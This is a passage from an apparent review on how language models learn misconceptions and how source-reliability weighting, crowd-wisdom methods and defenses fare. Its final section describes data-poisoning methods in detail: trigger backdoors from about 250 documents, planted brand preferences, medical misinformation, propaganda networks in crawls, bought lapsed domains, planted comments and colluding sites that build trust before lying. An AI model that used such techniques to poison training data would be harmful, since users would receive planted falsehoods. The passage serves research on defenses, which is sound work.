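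The signal can follow the training text even when that text is false. Slocum and colleagues used fine-tuning to plant false claims in models, and truth probes then tended to classify those claims as true in multiple-choice questions. Stating the claims in the prompt had a similar effect, but asking the model to scrutinize its beliefs weakened the effect of prompting more than that of fine-tuning. The probes were less reliable on chat transcripts, where they leaned toward the false claims even before fine-tuning.

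A probe can work correctly and still classify a planted falsehood as true. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions for calling a pattern of activity a representation of truth: it must carry information about truth, the model must use it, and it must be able to be wrong. By the third condition, a good probe for a model's beliefs should mark a false belief as true. Such a probe could reveal a dishonest answer, but not a false belief the model learned from its corpus.

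## Popular misconceptions and other shared errors

Many of the false beliefs a model learns from its corpus are ones people also hold. These errors are the hardest for any method of estimating source reliability, because the sources that repeat a popular misconception agree with one another and may be right about nearly everything else.

### A test made of misconceptions

TruthfulQA measures how often models repeat popular misconceptions. Lin and colleagues wrote its 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracies. They first wrote questions they expected some people to get wrong, tested them on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used this experience to write 380 more without testing them on the model. GPT-3 answered one question by saying that coughing can help stop a heart attack, and another by saying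 that you may develop arthritis if you crack your knuckles a lot.

The best model in 2021, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for a person who could use the internet. GPT-3's answers were both truthful and informative on 21 percent of the questions, compared with 87 percent for the person.

Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a true but uninformative answer, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues had picked many of the questions because GPT-3 failed them, so some quirk of the wording could have caused this trend. To check, they changed one to three words in each question to make ordinary trivia questions of the same form, and larger models did better on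 these. Rewording the original questions without changing their meaning made little difference to the scores. The trend also appeared in the GPT-Neo and GPT-J models, which were not used to select the questions. The larger models therefore probably did worse because they had learned the misconceptions better.

### What narrowed the gap

Most of these models had only been pretrained. Lin and colleagues expected fine-tuning to help more than making models larger, and later results support this. In the experiments described earlier, fine-tuning on truthful answers greatly raised one model's score, while another model's score fell as its pretraining continued.

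In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested five post-trained models, including GPT-4o, on 500 TruthfulQA questions and three other sets. The models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent across the four sets, so even the worst TruthfulQA result was better than the best in 2021, although the grading differed. All five models date from 2024. Current models are much more capable, so they probably make fewer of these mistakes.

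Post-training can also bring misconceptions back. Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the model's side of 3,667 exchanges in a warmer tone, kept the content the same and fine-tuned five models on the result. Errors on TruthfulQA rose by 8.4 percentage points, while scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed for four of the five. Fine-tuning two of the models on the same exchanges in a cold tone had no such effect. The warm training presumably didn't erase the facts, but made the models more likely to answer with something else. A good score on TruthfulQA may therefore reflect post-training, and doesn't show that pretraining separated truth from myth.

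The test has its own weaknesses. One outside researcher disagreed with 7 percent of a sample of its answers, and the human score of 94 percent comes from a single person. The questions have been public since 2021, so newer corpora probably contain many of them and their answers. Lin and colleagues also caution that the questions don't come from real users and cover each topic only shallowly.

TruthfulQA's main limitation for work on source reliability is that every question comes with a source for the correct answer, such as a Wikipedia page. The test therefore contains only misconceptions that some reputable source has already corrected. A model that repeated reputable sources could get almost everything right, so the test can't distinguish it from one with an internal signal for truth.

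### Seven sources against three experts

A made-up example shows why truth discovery fails on misconceptions. Ten sources answer the same ten questions. Three are experts and get all ten right. The other seven get the same six right, but share one popular misconception on each of the remaining four.

A vote picks the correct answer on the first six questions, where all ten sources agree, and the misconception on the other four. Measured against these results, the seven sources score 100 percent for reliability and the experts 60 percent. The next round gives the seven more weight than before, so further rounds only increase the program's confidence in the misconceptions.

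Now suppose that someone looks up the correct answers to two of the four contested questions and enters them as known facts. This helps less than one might expect:

| How the program scores sources | The seven | The experts | Winner on the other two contested questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the vote on all ten questions | 100% | 60% | Misconception |
| The same, with two contested answers known | 80% | 80% | Misconception |
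| Only on the two known contested answers | 0% | 100% | Truth |

In the second row, each group gets credit for the six easy questions and two of the contested ones. For the three experts, those two are the questions with known answers. For the other seven sources, they are the two misconceptions that the program still accepts. The groups' estimated reliabilities are therefore equal, so the seven outvote the three. Copy detection doesn't distinguish the groups either, because each now appears to share two mistakes.

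The third row uses only the known contested answers. A reliability of exactly 0 or 100 percent is too extreme an estimate to draw from two questions, so a program might add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each record, which changes the estimates to 25 and 75 percent. With ACCU's weights and ten possible wrong values, the experts then win the other two questions by 10.2 to 8.4.

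Li and colleagues warn that methods that initially trust all sources equally may depend on the majority, which is often wrong on difficult tasks. In one project that combined the output of 18 information extraction systems, 62 percent of the correct answers came from only one or two of the systems.

### How many ways there are to be wrong

Truth discovery also goes wrong on misconceptions when it already knows how reliable the sources are. ACCU gives a source with reliability A a weight of ln(nA/(1 − A)), where n is the number of possible wrong values. Suppose that two sources with a reliability of 0.9 disagree with four that have a reliability of 0.6:

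| Possible wrong values | Two sources at 0.9 | Four sources at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 1.6 |

With ten possible wrong values, the four mediocre sources outweigh the two better ones. The two sides tie when there are four possible wrong values. When there is only one, any two sources that are wrong must agree, so the value given by the better sources has a 94 percent probability of being correct.

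A popular misconception behaves like the last row even if the question has many possible answers. Cracking your knuckles could in principle cause many ailments, but people who are wrong about its effects tend to name arthritis.

Ideally a program would use a large n for birthdays and a small one for folk medicine. It could try to estimate how concentrated the wrong answers are from the claims, as POPACCU does, but that requires knowing which of the common answers is wrong. A small n also can't correct mistaken reliability estimates. In the ten-source example with two known answers, both groups have the same estimated reliability, so the seven outvote the experts for any n. With three known answers, the estimates are 90 percent for the experts and 70 percent for the seven. The experts then win the last question by 6.6 to 5.9 if n = 1, but lose it by 13.5 to 22.0 if n = 10.

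### Training on contradictory solutions

A language model may also treat scattered and concentrated errors differently, though it doesn't use ACCU's formula. Krestnikov tested this with 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

In one version of the corpus, the errors were random slips, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In the other, they were coherent, meaning that a single false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c, produced all the errors in problems of the same type. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on each corpus and measured which solutions the models gave higher probability.

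The usual measure is pair accuracy, the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the correct solution to one particular wrong one. As explained at the start, a model that only reproduces frequencies appears to prefer the truth on this measure when errors scatter. Krestnikov therefore compares the correct solution with every wrong one that the program generating the errors could have produced:

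share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(wrong)]

A model that only reproduces frequencies has a share of 50 percent, no matter how many errors are possible. The results for coherent errors below include only problems whose correct and wrong solutions were equally long, because models tend to assign higher probability to shorter texts.

| Parameters | Random errors, pair accuracy | Random errors, share | Coherent errors, share |
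|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

The largest of these models favored the correct solution over random errors by only 9 points, whereas pair accuracy suggests a margin of 37. The share was similar on a second corpus, at 59.4 percent. The smaller models' low shares don't mean that they preferred errors, since even on a related corpus with no errors, a model with 3.5 million parameters gave about a third of the probability to wrong solutions it had never seen.

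No model favored the truth over coherent errors. A plausible explanation is that correct solutions follow common rules, so learning one helps to predict the others, while a model has to memorize each random error separately. A consistent false rule makes false solutions just as predictable. On this explanation, training favors whatever is easiest to compress, which Krestnikov treats as an interpretation that the experiments have not established.

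The same happened with ordinary prose. Krestnikov took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and replaced names consistently, for example changing every "Paris" to "Tokyo". After training on an equal mix of true and altered paragraphs, the models preferred the true version in 46 to 49 percent of pairs.

When correct solutions and coherent errors were not equally common, models favored whichever was more common, as in the results described earlier, which came from the smallest models. Random errors had less influence. When the corpus contained four different random errors for every correct solution, so that only 20 percent of solutions were correct, a model with 86 million parameters still gave the correct solution a share of 36 percent.

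Krestnikov then tried errors that vary but follow a pattern. The false result of a multiplication was off by one of ten amounts, and a digit in the problem determined which. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters could learn this pattern. Their share for the correct solution was 43 to 45 percent, compared with 54 to 57 percent for random errors and about 50 percent for a single false rule. So errors can vary and still avoid the disadvantage of random errors, as long as the model can predict them. When the correct solution was compared with only the false one that the pattern selected, it kept 64 to 72 percent of the probability, so the lower share doesn't mean that the models preferred the false solutions. They may have been less sure of the right answer.

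One coherent rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication, was an exception. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution had a share of 56 percent. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. Adding steps that checked the results against other kinds of problems also seemed to help against coherent errors. Pair accuracy was 61 percent at the same size, but Krestnikov did not measure the correct solution's share.

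The current version of the paper withdraws three claims made in the first version: that models favor the truth more strongly when the false rules are more complex, that they do worse than chance against coherent errors, and that they prefer truth over random errors at every model size. Pair accuracy rose from 47 to 79 percent when the corpus used two false rules instead of one, but only because the second rule split the same probability between two wrong answers. The correct answer's share of the probability stayed at 48 percent. The worse-than-chance result was an effect of solution length.

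These models are small, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones. A popular misconception resembles a coherent error more than a random one, since it recurs in the same form and a model can predict it. If the result carries over, training alone will not lead a model to discount the misconception, and how often it appears in the corpus will matter most. The easiest misconceptions to correct may be those that contradict other things in the corpus, as the experiment with added checks suggests.

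### When reliable sources share the error

Unlike in the ten-source example, experts are sometimes wrong. For about three decades, biology textbooks gave the number of human chromosomes as 48. Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan corrected it to 46 in 1956. A program that scored the sources of 1950 would justifiably have rated those textbooks highly, but no weighting could have produced the correct number, because none of the sources contained it.

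A group of experts can also do worse than its members. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked art professionals to estimate the prices of 20th-century artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 percent chance of correctly placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10 percent of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and leaned toward a low price. This is sensible for one person, but a vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter.

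Language models share errors too, which matters if developers use several of them to rate sources or check claims. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more similar when the models are more accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a vote among them was right on 84.3 percent. The best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

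A standard formula estimates how many independent voters a group is worth. If N voters have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten models that served as judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. Even this may be too optimistic for misconceptions, because an average over all questions hides the few on which nearly every model makes the same mistake.

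### Known answers, topics and debunked myths

The most direct remedy is to give the program some correct answers. According to Li and colleagues, even a small set of known answers can improve truth discovery. Hossain and colleagues recommend using trusted examples to choose a voting method before applying it to new data. But the choice of questions matters. In the ten-source example, looking up the answers to the six easy questions would change nothing, since every source gets them right. Someone has to find questions on which a popular answer is wrong and make the program score sources on those separately.

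A list of known misconceptions like TruthfulQA's could be a starting point for estimating a source's reliability. Using it would assume that sources that avoid known misconceptions also avoid unknown ones, which is plausible for a careful medical site but less certain for a site that has copied a list of famous myths. The known answers would also come from reputable sources, so they could not expose an error those sources share, such as the old belief that humans have 48 chromosomes.

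Another remedy is to estimate reliability by topic. Li and colleagues describe methods that give a website several scores, such as one for each attribute or group of questions. A cooking site could then have a high score for recipes and a low one for nutrition. Without known answers, though, this can make the estimates worse. If the four contested questions form their own topic, the vote gives the seven sources 100 percent on that topic and the experts zero. Smaller topics also leave fewer claims for judging each source, and misconceptions aren't always confined to one topic.

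Before estimating reliability, a program has to distinguish pages that assert a myth from pages that debunk it. Suppose that 60 pages state that knuckle cracking causes arthritis and 40 explain that this is a myth. An extractor that overlooks the word "myth" records all 100 pages as supporting the claim. If the program then determines that the claim is false, it lowers its reliability estimates even for the 40 pages that were right. Fiction causes a similar problem. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, it named the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov invented for his stories.

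A language model that reads the whole passage could record whether the page endorses, rejects or merely reports each claim. A page debunking the claim that knuckle cracking causes arthritis would then count as a "no" on that question. Many corrections have this yes-or-no form because they deny a claim without offering an alternative. But yes-or-no questions are the ones where a method that uses only the claims can't distinguish truth from falsehood unless most sources are better than chance, and on misconceptions they may not be.

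Sorting the claims correctly in a database also doesn't guarantee that a model trained on the pages will sort them correctly. The negation experiments described earlier showed that models can come to believe claims that their training documents explicitly call false.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec and colleagues propose a way to overrule a mistaken majority without knowing any correct answers in advance. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how other people will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

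Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city in that state. A minority knows that the capital is Harrisburg and expects most people to get it wrong. Those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree.

Suppose that 90 percent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, but only 60 percent say yes because it isn't. People know both percentages but not which case is real, and before thinking about the question they consider the two equally likely. Someone who is inclined to say yes then works out the probability that Philadelphia is the capital as

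0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6

and predicts that 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78 percent of people will say yes. For someone inclined to say no, the probability is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2, and the same calculation predicts 66 percent. Since 60 percent of people are in the first group and 40 percent in the second, the average prediction is 73 percent. Only 60 percent actually say yes, so "no" is more popular than predicted and wins. Had Philadelphia been the capital, 90 percent would have said yes against an average prediction of about 77 percent, and "yes" would have won.

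Asking people how confident they are would not work as well. Prelec and colleagues prove that two questions can produce identical votes and confidence but have different correct answers. The predictions about other people add information that the votes don't contain.

Across 490 questions, the method made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48 percent fewer on state capitals but only 14 percent fewer on general knowledge, partly because most predictions there were close to an even split and seldom overturned the majority. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) later reported that even a little information about people's predictions helped in an experiment with rankings. But the method can only find an answer that the respondents' evidence supports, so it can be wrong when that evidence is misleading, as it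 probably would have been for the number of chromosomes.

### Tests on language models

The surprisingly popular method has done poorly when the voters are language models. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) pooled 125 answers per question from five open models and compared five ways of combining them, including majority voting and the surprisingly popular method. None was consistently better than a single answer. Choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80 percent of the time on a small set of expert-level questions, but no better than chance on the other sets. *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (Liu) tested related methods with four models on 871 code-review questions, and all of them were about a point less accurate than majority voting.

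The method needs a minority that knows the truth and expects the majority to be wrong. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that groups of models rarely contain such a minority. The models were better at predicting one another's answers than at answering correctly. They also agreed more often than chance when given a string of random characters and asked to choose one of four letters, although no choice was correct. Shared facts can't explain that agreement, so the models must also have similar biases in how they choose answers. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that when errors are correlated, no rule that uses only the models' own answers and predictions can reliably distinguish a unanimous correct answer from a unanimous error.

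Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) offer a further explanation in *Beyond Majority Voting*. They estimate each model's predictions from how its answers usually relate to the other models' answers. They prove that if models err independently and do better than guessing, this version of the method gives the correct answer a smaller average lead than majority voting does. Their own methods did better than majority voting in most tests. The best one estimates each model's accuracy from the pattern of agreement and weights its vote by the same formula as ACCU.

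They also tested these methods on 13,886 multiple-choice questions for which at least two of four strong models had chosen the same wrong option. The best method was right on 24.8 percent of them, a clear improvement over majority voting's 17.2 percent, but random guessing among four options would be right about 25 percent of the time.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) trains a model by rewarding answers that help predict what other models say. This made deceptive models more accurate without using any known answers, but those models may have already learned correct answers that they weren't giving. When every model has learned the same myth, a reward based on their answers does little to correct it.

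Nobody seems to have applied the surprisingly popular method to a training corpus. People who write web pages don't usually predict what others will say, but those who correct a myth often do, with phrases such as "contrary to popular belief". Those who repeat the myth seldom mention that anyone disagrees. A program could treat this difference as a sign of an informed minority.

Conspiracy sites, however, also say that most people are wrong. Suppose that 5 percent of pages state that the moon landings were fake and correctly predict that 5 percent of pages will agree, while the other 95 percent predict only 1 percent. The average prediction is then 1.2 percent, so the conspiracy theory, at 5 percent, is the surprisingly popular answer.

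## Planted falsehoods and borrowed reputations

Most people who repeat a popular misconception believe it and don't care how a program scores their websites, but someone who plants a falsehood may care a great deal. An organized group can publish the same false claim on many sites at once, so that the errors concentrate on a single value, like the coherent errors that small models failed to reject. The group can also reword each copy to evade duplicate detection. If it knows how a program scores sources, it can fill its sites with whatever raises the score, such as correct birthplaces.

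*Data poisoning* means planting text in training data to change a model's behavior. The planted text can teach the model a hidden behavior set off by a particular phrase, called a trigger, or it can change what the model tells everyone about a subject.

### Triggers and beliefs

The best-known result comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, in which Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Planting 100 documents was not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

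Planting 250 pages with a false height for Mount Everest wouldn't necessarily change the height a model gives. The earlier derivation showed that a model's best-fitting prediction matches the weighted share of documents in each context it can tell apart. The trigger phrase appears only in planted documents, so they supply all the evidence about what follows it, however large the rest of the corpus is. Many other pages give Everest's height, so the false height's share depends on how many there are. It would be 20 percent with 250 planted pages and 1,000 accurate ones, but only 1.2 percent with 20,000 accurate ones.

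Reliability weighting would not change the best-fitting prediction after a trigger, because a weight shared by every document containing the trigger cancels out. It might still prevent the model from learning the trigger. Giving 250 planted documents a weight of 0.2 is roughly like planting 50, which is fewer than the 100 that failed to implant a trigger. Nobody seems to have tested this, and an attacker could offset the lower weight by planting more documents. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar trigger, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether triggers survive realistic post-training.

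In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted preferences that didn't depend on a trigger. They pretrained models on web text mixed with short passages that favored one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They then measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to new statements favoring that company than to the same statements with the names swapped.

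They fixed the planted text's share of all tokens, not its amount. But their larger models trained on more text, so it is possible to compare two sizes at nearly equal amounts. The shifts are in percentage points, relative to a model of the same size without planted text:

| Parameters | Planted share | Planted tokens (approx.) | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
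| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |

The larger model saw about 11 times as much other text as the smaller one, but pretraining shifted both by about the same amount. The amount of planted text may therefore matter more than its share of the training data here too, possibly because few ordinary pages compare these companies so directly. Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of good answers, then removed most of the shift in the larger model.

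*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that planted preferences did survive post-training. The difference may be because its larger models had too little pretraining for their size, a weakness that Souly and colleagues point out. Neither study planted a claim that thousands of other pages contradict, so the number of pages needed to plant one is still unknown.

### What a planted fact changes

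Medical topics may be easier targets, because a tiny share of a corpus can be a large share of what it contains about one treatment. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues simulated planting medical misinformation in the Pile, an open training corpus. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the research took place, altering 0.001 percent of the training data significantly raised the risk of harmful answers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports a 4.8 percent increase in harmful answers. Standard benchmarks did not detect the change.

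As a defense, Alber and colleagues compared the models' answers with a knowledge graph, a database of relationships between medical concepts. In a simulation, this check caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content. Its F1 score of 85.7 percent implies that about a fifth of what it flagged was harmless. The check doesn't require finding the planted pages, but it depends on the graph being correct and covering the subject. Similarly, reliability weighting would help only if well-rated medical sites have written about the same treatment.

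Asking a model about a planted fact reveals only some of the fact's effects. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, continued training eight models on statements that gave countries the wrong capitals, with 1,000 statements per country. In direct comparisons of the true and false capitals, the models preferred the false one 95.8 to 100 percent of the time.

The models then answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four listed cities. From these answers, a fixed program chose one of eight cities as the capital. It chose the planted capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements, partly because it could correct one wrong answer. The program also chose other wrong cities more often. With Gemma-2-9B, its accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but choices of the planted capital rose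 by only 10.3.

The reverse also happened after training with 500 statements per country. In the smallest model, 63 choices changed from the true capital to the planted one, and 26 of these were for countries where the model still preferred the true capital in a direct comparison.

A second test used real posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In New South Wales, 183 people had faced legal action, and police had charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook users had claimed that police there arrested more than 180 arsonists. A model trained on the false posts generated claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. The misleading wording had this effect even when the posts gave the number as 24, so a program that scored those posts only by their figures would have missed the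 problem.

### Propaganda networks in chatbot answers

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that mostly republish Telegram posts. According to ISD, an institute that studies disinformation, the network has published more than 5.8 million articles through 87 sites. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that pages from the network are in Common Crawl, a web archive used to build many training corpora. It also finds signs that models have learned from these pages.

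In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33 percent of answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) object that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions, chose obscure ones, and did not separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. In their own test of four chatbots, 5 percent of 416 answers supported the claims and 8 percent cited the network, mostly in response to very specific questions. They attribute this to *data voids*, topics that reliable sources hardly cover. Their test was small too, with 13 questions asked on a single day.

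The Ukrainian news site Mezha reports a later audit by NewsGuard, and InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports another by the think tank Demos. NewsGuard also worked on the test in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The most recent audit is *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) by GDI, an organization that tracks disinformation.

| Audit | Subject | Result |
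|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Pravda network claims | 33% repeated them |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Pravda network claims | 5% supported them |
| NewsGuard, later in 2025 | False claims | 35% repeated them, up from 18% a year earlier |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by a sanctioned Russian foundation | About 17% supported them, 52% refuted them |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran | About 75% debunked them |
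| GDI, October 2026 | Contested or false claims in data voids | About 70% repeated them |

These percentages don't form a trend, because the audits chose different questions and counted different things. GDI's figure includes answers that repeated a claim and then questioned it. Claude Sonnet 5 presented the claim as true in 28 percent of its answers that repeated one, and Mistral Large did so in 48 percent. Google objected that NPR's questions were rare and that many of the answers counted as failures still gave useful context. The high rate in data voids does fit the explanation that Alyukov and colleagues propose.

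The audits also provide little evidence about training, because the chatbots could search the web. NewsGuard attributes the rise from 18 to 35 percent to live search. When GDI blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches, answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. Ten answers agreed with the claim in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to show an effect.

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026) provides better evidence about training. It combines six studies and concludes that governments already influence models' answers through the media they control. Models describe governments more favorably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This is only a correlation, so the researchers also studied China's state media in detail. If most outlets in a language print the same official account, scoring sources by agreement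 will favor that account, just as it favors a popular misconception.

Weighting by outside ratings can't fill a data void either. Suppose 250 planted pages and 50 honest ones describe the same event, all on unknown sites. Reducing every unknown site's weight to 0.2 leaves the planted version with 83 percent of the total weight. If well-rated sites had published another 200 honest pages, the same weights would lower its share from 50 to 19 percent. But these weights also penalize unknown sites that are right, including new ones that correct an outdated figure.

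### Reputations that change hands

If a page on a well-rated site counts five times as much as one on an unknown site, planting a falsehood there becomes five times as valuable. An attacker can do this by buying a web address after its owner stops paying for it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, note that attackers already buy such addresses for their "residual trust". They examined ten image datasets that listed web addresses instead of storing the images. In 2022, $1,000 would have bought lapsed addresses that hosted at least 0.02 to 0.79 percent of a dataset's images, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were generally more exposed.

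Text corpora usually store the text itself, so a new owner can't alter pages that a developer has already collected. But a rating from before the sale could give the new owner's pages a high weight in the next crawl. For the image datasets, Carlini and colleagues recommend recording a digital fingerprint of each file and rejecting downloads that don't match it, and six of the ten datasets now use this check. The check also rejects files with harmless changes, such as a resized image, and it wouldn't help judge new articles on a news site. Developers who weight websites would instead have to check for changes of ownership and rate those sites again.

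A falsehood can also benefit from a site's reputation without a change of owner if someone posts it in a comment. Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4 percent of pages in a Common Crawl sample. Typical corpus filters score the whole page. In a simulation, replacing ordinary comments with planted ones had no significant effect on whether pages passed. A site-level reliability weight would have the same weakness, because a comment below a newspaper article would get the newspaper's weight. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing versions of a page over time.

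Links can transfer reputation too. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cited the network, and ISD found hundreds of other web pages that linked to it. A program that predicts a site's credibility from its links could rate the network as more credible because of these links, even when a page links to it only to criticize it.

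### Honest until it matters

Someone can also build a reputation from nothing. Suppose that two sites each make 1,000 claims, of which 990 are easy and correct, and use the other ten to promote a fake cure. Each has a reliability of 0.99. With ten possible wrong values, ACCU selects the fake cure, because it gives the two sites a combined weight of 13.8, slightly more than the 13.5 it gives three honest medical sites that each have a reliability of 0.9.

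Adding more easy facts to the test would not expose these sites, because an honest site and one that plans to lie later have the same record until the lie. A program can allow for this by limiting how much any record counts. If it assumes that 5 percent of sites would lie about the cure whatever their record, the reliabilities on that question fall to 0.94 and 0.855. The honest sites then have the higher total, 12.2 to 10.1. But a third planted site would raise the planted sites' total to 15.2, so the program also has to detect that those sites are coordinated.

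Researchers have studied this kind of collusion in crowdsensing, in which many people send in measurements from their phones. The 2017 survey *Quality of Information in Mobile Crowdsensing* listed it as an unsolved problem and noted that most methods assumed nobody was attacking the system. It also criticized them for treating each source's reliability as fixed, an assumption that a site with a long honest record can exploit.

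*RDPP-TD* (2025) simulated such attacks. CRH, a truth discovery method that minimizes weighted disagreement, performed well when malicious participants acted separately. But when 20 or 40 percent of participants colluded, simple averaging was 62.5 percent more accurate than CRH, probably because CRH gives more weight to sources that agree with one another. Every method became less accurate when 60 percent of participants colluded.

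Using participants' reputations from earlier tasks gave some protection against colluders, but this assumes that the colluders have not already earned good reputations. When 40 percent of participants were malicious, raising their initial reputation from 0.2 to 0.5 lowered the study's measure of data quality from 0.976 to 0.913. The loss was larger when more participants were malicious.

The defenses in earlier sections rest on assumptions that colluders can try to break. Copy detection depends on the program recognizing some of the shared claims as false, and giving related sites a single vote requires knowing who runs them. Checking sites against known answers works only if their owners can't predict which questions will be checked. Otherwise, they could answer those correctly and lie about something else, such as a recent event whose details nobody has confirmed yet.
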